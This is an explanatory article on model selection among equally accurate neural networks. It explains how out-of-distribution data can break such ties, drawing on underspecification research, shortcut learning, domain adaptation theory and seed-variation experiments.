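# Choosing among models that tie on ordinary tests by testing them on data from outside the training distribution

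## What it means for models to tie

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer who has trained several models for the same task picks one to use. The usual rule is to pick the model that scores best on examples not used in its training. This rule does not settle the choice when several models tie for the best score, as neural networks often do, and tied models can behave very differently on another kind of data. One way to choose between them is therefore to test them on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a source that differs from the source of the training examples in some respect that matters for the task.

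### Training and the held-out test

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer, such as "cow". Developers collect inputs together with the right answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the model's answers on these examples come close to the labels. In a neural network, the weights start at random values, and the algorithm usually goes through the examples in random order. A single number, the random seed, determines both the starting values and the order.

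A model could do well on its training examples just by memorizing them, so developers set some examples aside for testing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of splitting the collected data at random, then training on one part and testing on the other. Because the split is random, both parts are samples from the same source, the training distribution, so the held-out examples are called in-distribution.

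Let L(f) be the probability that model f gives a wrong answer on an example drawn from the training distribution. The model's score, its share of mistakes on n held-out examples, estimates L(f) with a standard error of √(L(1 − L)/n). For a model with a true error of 5 per cent and 10,000 held-out examples, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. The score therefore reliably predicts how often the model will be wrong on further examples from the same source. The test is so useful because this prediction holds whatever goes on inside the model. But the score is an average over one source, so it doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong or how it would do on inputs from anywhere else.

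Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that a random split also hides how data varies between sources. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from that collection, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike, but it discarded the record of what changes from one writer to the next, which one would want to know before using the model on a new writer's digits.

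### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard example in this field comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-recognition service photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence, but it gave cows on a beach labels such as "water" and "seashore", and at best "mammal". They then measured the same weakness in pictures from twenty wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19 per cent of animal pictures wrong at camera locations included in its training data and 41 per cent wrong at new ones, although the region and its species were the same.

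Arjovsky and colleagues turned the observation into a thought experiment about telling cows from camels, in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts. In the extreme version, every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal's shape and one that labels green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel" both score 100 per cent on held-out photographs from the collection. On a photograph of a cow on a beach, the first outputs "cow" and the second "camel".

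The background colour is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the target setting, where the model will be used. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the target setting as well as on the data. If the classifier will only ever sort pictures from these pastures and deserts, relying on the grass does no harm. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case in which a shortcut did do harm. A model that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

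### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call the condition behind such ties underspecification. They use "pipeline" to mean the full procedure of training and validating a model, and a pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Because underspecification is a property of the pipeline, nobody can find it by examining a single model.

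The models in question form the near-optimal set. If F is the collection of models that the procedure could return and m is the lowest in-distribution error among them, the near-optimal set contains every f in F with

L(f) ≤ m + ε,

where ε is a margin too small to justify a choice. For a neural network nobody can list this set in full. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, sample it instead: they train the same network 100 times with different seeds and keep the models whose accuracy comes within ε of the best. How large the set is depends partly on the task. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, notes that where outcomes are noisy the set can be large even for a small ε.

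The 2020 version of the underspecification paper illustrates the problem without a neural network, using an epidemic model fitted to the first weeks of an outbreak. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of (R₀ − 1)/D, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects and D is the number of days a case stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both for R₀ = 2 and D = 5 and for R₀ = 3 and D = 10, so the two pairs fit the early counts equally well. In the textbook model, the share of the population infectious at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, which gives 15 per cent for the first pair and 30 per cent for the second. The peaks in the paper's own examples differ by orders of magnitude, according to Datanami's *Googlers Speak Out on the Scourge of ML Underspecification* (2020).

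A later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), explains that a developer has several requirements in mind, such as that the cow classifier should work on a beach, but the pipeline enforces only accuracy on held-out data. The pipeline may well be able to return a model that also meets the other requirements, but whether it does can depend on the seed, the order of the data, or even the hardware.

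### When the training data reward the shortcut

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older and better-known failure, in which the training data favour the wrong model. Colored MNIST, a dataset built by Arjovsky and colleagues, is a clear example of the older failure. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but the experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that relies on the digit's shape can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80 per cent of the examples in one training set and 90 per cent in another, but in only 10 per cent of the examples in the test set.

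Ordinary training produced models with 87.4 per cent accuracy in the training settings and 17.1 per cent in the test setting, far worse than guessing. Models that saw only grey pictures scored 73.5 and 73.0 per cent respectively. The two kinds of model do not tie, because the colour-dependent model would score much higher on held-out data from the training settings. A developer who chose by that score would always pick the wrong model. The remedy has to be a change in the data or the training objective, since the better model is not among those with near-optimal scores.

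The two situations differ in whether the intended feature suffices by itself. The best scorer must use the sand if some camels are too blurred to identify without it, but doesn't need it if the animal is always clear. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks of the second kind, in which the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and a simple rule can use it. Even there, standard training produced classifiers that relied partly on the background. The more strongly the background was correlated with the label in training, the worse the classifiers did when the experimenters reversed the correlation. They trace this to imbalances in the training data that affect how the algorithm arrives at its solution. This matters for model selection because, even when a good model with a perfect score exists,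 a developer who trains ten or fifty candidates may find that all of them rely partly on the background.

### Equal scores and equal answers

"Tied" can mean that two models have the same score, or that they give nearly the same answers. Two models can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which their answers differ, cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 5 per cent error each may make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different inputs and disagree on 10 per cent of them all. The two cow classifiers make no errors on photographs from the collection, so they cannot disagree on those photographs.

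The choice between models that are almost equally accurate can settle the outcome for an individual. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied models that predict whether a defendant will offend again, a task with frequent errors. They compared a baseline model with competitors whose accuracy was within 1 per cent of its own. One competitor disagreed with the baseline on 17 per cent of individuals, and for 44 per cent of individuals at least one competitor did. On a related dataset about violent offences, the share with conflicting predictions was 72.9 per cent among African-Americans and 37.2 per cent among white people.

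Apicella and colleagues found that disagreement among tied models did not rise with their number. Varying the starting weights often gave a smaller near-optimal set with more disagreement, while varying the order of the data tended to give a larger set whose predictions were fairly consistent. The number of tied models is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice among them matters.

Models that give identical answers can still reach them from different evidence, as the two cow classifiers do. Apicella and colleagues looked for such differences using attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an answer. When two models agreed on an input, the parts their maps ranked highest often differed. The researchers caution that this does not prove the models work differently inside, so it would give a developer only a reason for suspicion.

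### Where the idea came from

Statisticians have long known that several sets of parameter values can fit the same observations equally well, as in the epidemic example. They say that such parameters are not identified. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the observation that equally accurate models can contradict each other back to McCullagh and Nelder in 1989. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Researchers in this area call the near-optimal set a Rashomon set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) found 80 papers with such sets as a central theme.

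Research on shortcuts developed separately, partly from animal psychology. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, which surprised researchers because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

D'Amour and 39 colleagues, most of them at Google, posted their paper in November 2020. They had retrained image, medical and language systems with little changed except the seed, and found that models with near-identical held-out scores differed far more on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check one stated requirement that in-distribution scores don't check. MIT Technology Review's *The Way We Train AI is Fundamentally Flawed* (2020) suggested that underspecification might be a bigger problem than data shift, the mismatch between training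 data and the data a model meets in use. The comparison is loose, because both problems are involved when the background classifier fails, which happens only when the pictures change. The effect was already known from Breiman's work. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, presents the study as a large-scale test of it, and adds that he noticed a small version of the same experiment in Breiman's paper only after finishing the study. Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* was therefore wrong to call the problem "previously unknown". The 2020 paper added evidence that the effect occurs in the kinds of systems companies deploy, and in properties their users care about.

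Breiman dealt with the multitude of good models by averaging them. D'Amour doubts that this is enough, because averaging contradictory causal explanations rarely yields the right one. In his group's experiments, the averaged model sometimes did worse on a stress test than the best model in the average. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, add that many different averages may fit the data equally well, in which case the averages tie too. A developer who wants the classifier that relies on the animal rather than the background still has to identify it among its rivals. The held-out photographs cannot help, because every one of them shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand.

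## Why data from another setting can break the tie

A single photograph of a cow on a beach would distinguish the two classifiers. The epidemic example works the same way, and there we can calculate exactly what data from the training distribution cannot determine.

### What early case counts leave open

The simulation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, an infected person passes the disease to β others a day, and stays infectious for D days on average, so a fraction 1/D of the infected recover each day. If s and i are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then

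ds/dt = −βsi and di/dt = βsi − i/D.

At the start, s is almost 1, so di/dt is almost (β − 1/D)i. The early counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D.

Suppose the counts grow at 0.3 a day, so they double every 2.3 days. All three pairs of values below fit (0.37 is rounded).

| β (infections per day) | D (days infectious) | R₀ = βD | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
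| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 0.35 | 20 | 7 | 58% |

The last column comes from the peak formula used earlier. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R₀, because each case then infects one other person. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(R₀s), and integrating from s = 1 down to s = 1/R₀ gives i = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀. In a city of a million people, the three pairs predict about 5,000, 230,000 and 580,000 people infected at the peak.

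If a health department counted early cases more thoroughly, or added counts from other cities at the same stage, it would know the growth rate more precisely but be no closer to choosing a row of the table. Clum and Mixon (2020), in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, make this argument about counts that record when people fall ill but not when they recover. Such counts follow a curve of the form a + be^(ct). For every pair of β and D with β − 1/D = c, some starting numbers of infected and recovered people reproduce a, b and c. The exponential is only an approximation, so the pairs do produce slightly different counts, but Clum and Mixon expect noise to hide the differences.

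Waiting would help because the pairs diverge once susceptible people become scarce, but by then the forecast is much less useful. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) cites an earlier analysis which found that estimates of the transmission rate become more precise only just before the peak, and estimates of the recovery rate only just after it. The paper's own results are even less favorable.

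A different kind of measurement settles the choice. If doctors follow some patients and find that they stay infectious for about five days, β has to be 0.3 + 1/5 = 0.5. *Epidemic modelling* (2008) gives the general rule that each growth rate corresponds to exactly one R₀ once the latent and infectious periods are known. Even a rough measurement helps. At this growth rate R₀ equals 1 + 0.3D, so an infectious period of four to six days puts the peak between 19 and 28 per cent, which rules out the other two rows.

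The same difficulty arose during the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when people caught the disease from both living patients and the bodies of the dead. Weitz and Dushoff (2014), in *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, showed that many combinations of the two transmission rates fit the early case counts equally well. If bodies stay infectious for four days, rates of 0.05 a day from the living and 0.71 from the dead produce practically the same growth as rates of 0.25 and 0.20. The dead cause 87 per cent of infections under the first combination and 27 per cent under the second, so the growth curve alone cannot show how many infections safer burials would prevent. Contact tracing provides separate evidence about the share caused by the dead. Of 701 patients, 67 reported contact with the dead but with no living patient, and another 148 reported contact with both, which suggests a share between 10 and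 30 per cent. Weitz and Dushoff warn that the true share may lie outside this range if funerals spread the disease to many people at once, but the tracing is still strong evidence against 87 per cent.

### Why the gap between two models depends on their disagreements

For classifiers, the corresponding evidence is a set of labelled inputs on which the candidates give different answers. Take two classifiers f and g that answer yes or no, and any source of examples. Let d be their disagreement rate on that source. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these inputs add the same amount, c, to both error rates. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. If f is right on a share a of the disagreements, then

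error of f = c + d(1 − a),

error of g = c + da,

and subtracting one from the other gives

error of g − error of f = d(2a − 1).

Since a lies between 0 and 1, the factor 2a − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the two error rates cannot differ by more than d. With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong when they disagree. The gap is then d times the difference between the shares of disagreements that f and g get right, so it still cannot exceed d.

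The formula shows that two models can tie in two ways. They may hardly ever disagree, in which case no data from the training distribution, even held-out data, can give a reason to prefer one, as Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Or they may disagree fairly often, with each right in about half of those cases. Either way, more in-distribution data only makes the estimate of a near-zero gap more precise. In another setting, d and a can both change.

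Suppose f and g disagree on 0.1 per cent of in-distribution inputs and on 25 per cent of inputs in the target setting, and that f is right on nine tenths of the disagreements there. Their in-distribution error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 0.2 points calculated earlier. In the target setting, their error rates differ by 0.25 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

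### How many labels the choice takes

Only the disagreements bear on which model is better, so the developer can label some of them and pick the model that is right more often. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the risk of a wrong choice. For m disagreements drawn at random, the probability that f fails to win more than half of them is at most

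exp(−2m(a − ½)²).

With a = 0.9 and m = 10, the bound is e^(−3.2), or about 4 per cent, so ten labelled disagreements are enough to identify the better model with more than 95 per cent probability. The bound is loose because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the observations. With just three disagreements, the exact probability that the majority favours f is 97 per cent.

In the target setting the models disagree on one input in four, so a developer who labels inputs at random must label about 40 to find ten disagreements. In-distribution, where they disagree on only one input in a thousand, finding ten would take about 10,000 labels. A developer who first runs both models and labels only the inputs on which they differ needs just ten labels, and several methods described later use this idea. The number of labels needed rises steeply as the better model's advantage shrinks.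 The table uses the same disagreement rates, 25 and 0.1 per cent, and the same 95 per cent certainty. Its last column assumes that the better model wins the same share of disagreements in-distribution as in the target setting.

| Share of disagreements the better model gets right | Error gap in the target setting | Labelled disagreements needed | Random target examples | Random in-distribution examples |
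|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points | 10 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 12.5 points | 24 | 96 | 24,000 |
| 60% | 5 points | 150 | 600 | 150,000 |

But there is no reason to expect that share to be the same in both settings. The in-distribution examples show only which model wins the rare disagreements on familiar inputs. Among the cow and camel pictures, those might be a few blurred photographs in which the pasture is easier to make out than the animal. If f won only 30 per cent of such cases, a large enough in-distribution sample would reliably favour g. By choosing g, the developer would gain 0.04 percentage points on familiar inputs and lose 20 in the target setting.

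With k candidates, the best one has to beat k − 1 rivals. The probability that at least one rival beats it is at most the sum of the probabilities that each rival does, a rule called the union bound. If the best candidate wins at least 90 per cent of its disagreements with every rival, and the sample contains m disagreements with each, the probability of a wrong choice is at most (k − 1)e^(−0.32m). To be 95 per cent certain of choosing the best candidate, a tester needs 17 disagreements per rival with ten candidates and 24 with a hundred. The same random sample can be used for all the comparisons. If every rival disagrees with the best candidate on a quarter of target inputs, about 70 labelled examples are enough for ten candidates and about 100 for a hundred.

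Lee and colleagues give a bound that needs no information about disagreements. Let Δ be the gap in target error between the best candidate and the runner-up, and δ the acceptable probability of a wrong choice. If every measured error rate is within Δ/2 of its true value, the best candidate also has the lowest measured error. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of N candidates and adding up the risks shows that

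2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

random target labels are enough. For a gap of 20 points and a 5 per cent risk, this comes to 300 labels for ten candidates and 415 for a hundred. The numbers are higher than in the previous calculation because the bound ignores the fact that all the candidates answer the same inputs.

Both calculations show that adding candidates requires few extra labels as long as the best one is well ahead of the rest. But a larger pool is likely to contain a close runner-up. If the gap is 2 points instead of 20, picking the best of ten takes about 30,000 labels by Lee and colleagues' formula. A developer can usually avoid collecting that many by accepting any candidate within a few points of the best, since choosing a runner-up that is 2 points worse does little harm.

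### What the new data must be like

Data from a new setting can break the tie only if the candidates disagree on it and the one that does better on it is also better in the target setting. The developer can check for disagreement without labels by running the candidates on the new inputs and counting how often their answers differ. The candidates would still agree on photographs from another farm with the same green pasture, so those photographs would not help.

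If the new data are a random sample from the target setting, the models' ranking on them will match their ranking in that setting, except for sampling error. Often the data come from somewhere else, such as a hospital willing to share its scans, and the model that does better there may do worse in the target setting. For example, in flash photographs taken at night on the same pastures and deserts, the ground is bright and the animal is hard to make out. The two cow classifiers would disagree on many of these photographs, and the background classifier would be more accurate. A developer who trusted this result would pick the wrong model for beaches. The same problem occurs in Colored MNIST, where the colour-dependent model does better in both training settings but worse in the test setting.

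### Why in-distribution data cannot show that the rankings match

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that receive labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution, and must return a classifier for the target. Any rule that uses such data to choose among candidate models is a learner in this sense, so the paper's results apply to model selection too.

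In one of their constructions, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The source contains only odd multiples of a tiny step, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even multiples. The target labels may be all 0 or all 1, and the learner's data look the same either way. A classifier that misclassifies a share p of target inputs under one labelling misclassifies a share 1 − p under the other, so its error is at least one half under at least one of them. From this they prove that for every learner and every sample size, there is a labelling of the target under which the learner's error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

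This happens even though the example satisfies covariate shift, the popular assumption that any given input has the same label, or the same chance of each label, in the source and target data. The assumption holds here because no input occurs in both. The source and target inputs can also be made as close together as we like.

If the target labels in this example are all 1, no simple classifier does well in both places, so the example may seem unfair. Another of their constructions avoids this problem and closely resembles a choice between tied models. The classifiers are thresholds, which answer 1 below some number t and 0 above it. Source inputs are spread from 0 to 1, and their labels are 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0. A threshold at 0.97 is wrong only above 0.99, an error of 1 per cent, and a threshold at 1 is wrong only between 0.97 and 0.99, an error of 2 per cent.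 All target inputs lie above 0.99, in the spaces between source inputs. If their labels are 1, the threshold at 1 is always right there and the threshold at 0.97 is always wrong; if their labels are 0, the reverse is true. In either case some classifier does well in both places, but the data are not enough to identify it. Narrower intervals would make the two source errors arbitrarily close without changing the outcome in the target.

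Most people would guess that the target inputs have the label 1, because the source inputs just beside them do. Re-weighting, a common technique, leads to the same labels. It gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs, then picks the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which here is the threshold at 1. Ben-David and colleagues use a pair of similar examples to show that re-weighting can reduce the target error from 100 per cent to almost nothing, or raise it from nothing to almost 100 per cent, depending on labels the learner has not seen. It is often sensible to assume that neighbouring inputs share a label, but source data cannot confirm that this is true of the target.

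Performance does carry over from source to target under some conditions. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the standard guarantee, which holds for every classifier h in the class under consideration:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + A + λ.

Here λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. The term A is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between their disagreement rates in the two places. In the earlier example, f and g disagreed on 0.1 per cent of source inputs and 25 per cent of target inputs, so A is at least 24.9 percentage points and the guarantee is weak for both models. This is unavoidable, because the guarantee is strong only when λ is small and every pair of candidates disagrees about equally often in both places. Source scores then predict target scores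 well, but models that almost always agree in the source remain tied in the target. If some pair disagrees much more often in the target, the choice between them matters and source scores are no longer enough to make it.

A developer can estimate A from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, without such labels, neither a small A nor a small λ alone is enough, even when covariate shift holds. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that covariate shift cannot replace either condition and is redundant when both hold.

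Source error can also limit target error when the source contains some of everything that occurs in the target. Suppose the labelling rule is the same in both places and every target input is at least C times as likely in the source as in the target. Ben-David shows that the target error is then at most the source error divided by C. If cows on sand make up 0.1 per cent of the source and 25 per cent of the target, C can be no larger than 1/250. Guaranteeing a target error below 10 per cent would then require a source error below 0.04 per cent. If the source contains no cows on sand, C is 0 and there is no guarantee.

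These theorems describe worst cases, so they don't imply that choosing by in-distribution scores usually fails. They show that when it works, it does so because the two settings are related in some way that in-distribution data cannot establish. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, in-domain validation is not a reliable way to select for out-of-distribution performance, and that the choice needs another basis, such as an out-of-distribution validation set or expert knowledge of the task. Labelled data from a third setting do not remove the problem, because we can count them as part of the source, and the same argument then applies to any target that differs from both. The negative results stop applying only when the learner has labelled examples from the target, which is why the ten labelled disagreements could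 settle a choice that no amount of in-distribution data is guaranteed to settle.

### One new setting separates only some of the candidates

Suppose that every cow in the collection is black and white as well as on grass, and every camel is brown. Three classifiers now tie, one relying on the background, one on the coat and one on the animal's shape. A picture of a black-and-white cow on a beach eliminates the one that relies on the background. The other two both answer "cow", and they will keep agreeing however many such pictures the developer adds. The developer needs a picture of a brown cow to separate them. Once the beach pictures have been collected, they are another familiar source, and the remaining classifiers can still tie on the old and new data together.

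*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* gives a theoretical example using simple neural networks whose first layer has random weights that stay fixed during training. Two such networks with independently drawn first layers have practically the same in-distribution error. For either network, however, there is a small shift that, when added to every input, triples that network's error and hardly changes the other's. Which network does better on shifted data therefore depends on the direction of the shift.

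The paper also reports correlations between stress tests in a real task, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained 100 models that differed only in their random seeds and had accuracies between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the ordinary test set. They then ranked the models on a dozen stress tests and compared the rankings. Two versions of a test built around antonyms gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.8. Another test, HANS, targets models that treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. Its correlations with the other tests ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, so a developer who picked the model with the best HANS score would have learned almost nothing about how that model handles antonyms, spelling mistakes or numbers.

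## How far tied models diverge when measured

Researchers measure how much tied models differ by running one training procedure many times, changing only the random seed or a similarly arbitrary choice. They check that the resulting models score nearly the same in-distribution, then compare them on other data. A new seed is about the smallest change a developer can make, so these experiments sample only part of the near-optimal set and probably understate how much its models differ.

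### One procedure, 278 seeds

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. Language models usually train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, and the loss measures how bad its predictions are. In fine-tuning, it trains further on examples of one task.

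The pretraining text in this experiment described a map of 5,175 cities through statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities identified by code numbers. The text never gave coordinates, so a model could learn where the cities lay only from such statements. The models were then fine-tuned on a new task, finding the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions combined cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

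The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5 per cent band. After fine-tuning, the median model answered 89 per cent of new questions of the familiar kind correctly, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Always giving the most common angle would score 10 per cent, and models whose pretraining text never related the two groups of cities scored at most 20 per cent. By that standard, 216 of the 278 models showed no real ability to combine the groups. Only 15 scored 30 per cent or more, so a developer who trained ten models would have a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one that good, and would need to train about fifty for a 94 per cent chance.

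Pretraining loss was little help in finding the good models. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 good ones, and a random choice of 27 would contain 1.5 on average. Probing the models' internal representations identified more of them. Over all 278 models, lower loss was associated with higher accuracy on the mixed questions (correlation −0.41), so Yang and Park also compared models at equal loss. They fine-tuned 266 models from the point in pretraining at which each first reached the same loss, and accuracy on the mixed questions still ranged from 8 to 45 per cent. The models that did well from this earlier point were mostly the ones that did well from the end of pretraining (correlation 0.84).

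Accuracy on the familiar fine-tuning questions was somewhat more informative, with a correlation of 0.51. But many models that failed on the mixed questions matched the successful models on the familiar ones.

The seed used in fine-tuning mattered less than the one used in pretraining. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each, the choice of pretrained model accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in accuracy. They also took the starting weights and data orders of ten runs and pretrained a model with each of the 90 new combinations. Starting weights from a good run did no better than others when the data order changed, so a developer can't find a good set of starting weights and reuse it. Data orders from good runs also did no better than others with new starting weights.

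The range from 7 to 50 per cent exaggerates the usual difference between two of these models. Most scored near the bottom of that range, and the standard deviation across the 43 randomly chosen models was only 3.6 percentage points. Each score is the highest that the model reached during fine-tuning. Two of the good models had fallen to between 25 and 27 per cent by the end, and a developer would need labelled mixed questions to know when to stop fine-tuning.

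Yang and Park also compared seeds in Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. They fine-tuned these models on facts about 400 invented people, giving the city each person lived in and the country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the training text also asked which country the person lived in. On the same question about the other 160 people, the models with 160 million weights scored between 21 and 32 per cent, and those with 410 million scored between 30 and 54 per cent. If the test had only 160 questions, one per person, ten equally good models could easily show a range of 11 or 12 points by luck. The range for the smaller models could therefore be noise, but the range for the larger ones is twice as wide as luck would normally produce.

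### Image classifiers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger and more accurate network, all starting from the same pretrained weights. They tested both sets of models on deliberately corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

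| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 should be about 5 points above the average, at roughly 25 per cent. Choosing that copy would help, but the average BiT copy is right more than twice as often as that. A developer who needs a classifier for pixelated pictures would do better to train a different kind of model than to pick the best of many ResNet-50 copies trained from different seeds.

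On ObjectNet, the copies gave very different answers but had almost the same accuracy. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures. Part of the increase comes from the kinds of object in ObjectNet, since the copies disagreed on 25 per cent of the ImageNet pictures that show those same kinds. Their ObjectNet scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The formula for the gap between two models implies that each copy was right on nearly the same share of the disagreements. The choice between copies therefore hardly affected overall accuracy, although counting disagreements without labels would have suggested a large effect.

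### Medical predictions

In the medical experiments, the unfamiliar data resembled changes a clinic might face. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The researchers scored each copy by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen diseased eye as higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. These scores varied more among the copies on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies gave risk estimates that matched the actual frequency of disease equally well for each of the four familiar cameras, but not for the fifth.

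A second system predicted from hospital records whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 models, five seeds for each of three similar network designs, on data drawn from the records of 703,782 patients. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure combining how many cases a model detects with how many of its alarms are correct.

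A model that predicts risk from patients' medical records can rely on their physiology or on the habits of the staff. Most patients have a routine blood test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring also have tests at other times. The hour of a test is therefore related to a patient's risk, but this relationship may differ between hospitals. To see how far the models relied on it, the researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and spread further apart. Two models that differed only in their seeds each reversed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the training data did not require the models to use it.

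D'Amour and colleagues also tested genetic risk scores, which involve no neural network or random seed. A genetic risk score is a weighted sum over many genetic variants, and theirs predicted the pressure inside the eye. Some variants are so closely correlated that they are almost interchangeable as predictors, so researchers usually group them in clusters and use one from each. The team built 1,000 scores that used different members of the clusters. All of them predicted about equally well for new British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Accuracy varied far more for participants whom the study classed as non-British. Its rank correlation with accuracy for British participants was only 0.135, so choosing a score by its British results would have worked little better for the non-British group than choosing at random. The variants chosen by a popular software tool gave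 slightly better predictions than most for the British group, but were no better than the rest for the non-British group.

### Language inference

The clearest differences between tied models come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added layer that outputs the answer.

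The models got between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent of the ordinary examples right, and pairs of models gave the same answer on 93 per cent of them on average. All 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

The researchers then used HANS, the stress test built around shared words. In one group of examples, subject and object are swapped, so a model must decide whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19. On a second group, in which the first sentence contained an additional phrase such as "by the manager", it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so even the best models had learned only some of the grammar that the test requires. On a third group, in which the first sentence was passive, no model scored above 4 per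 cent. Choosing the right model could therefore improve accuracy a lot on the first two groups, but very little on passive sentences.

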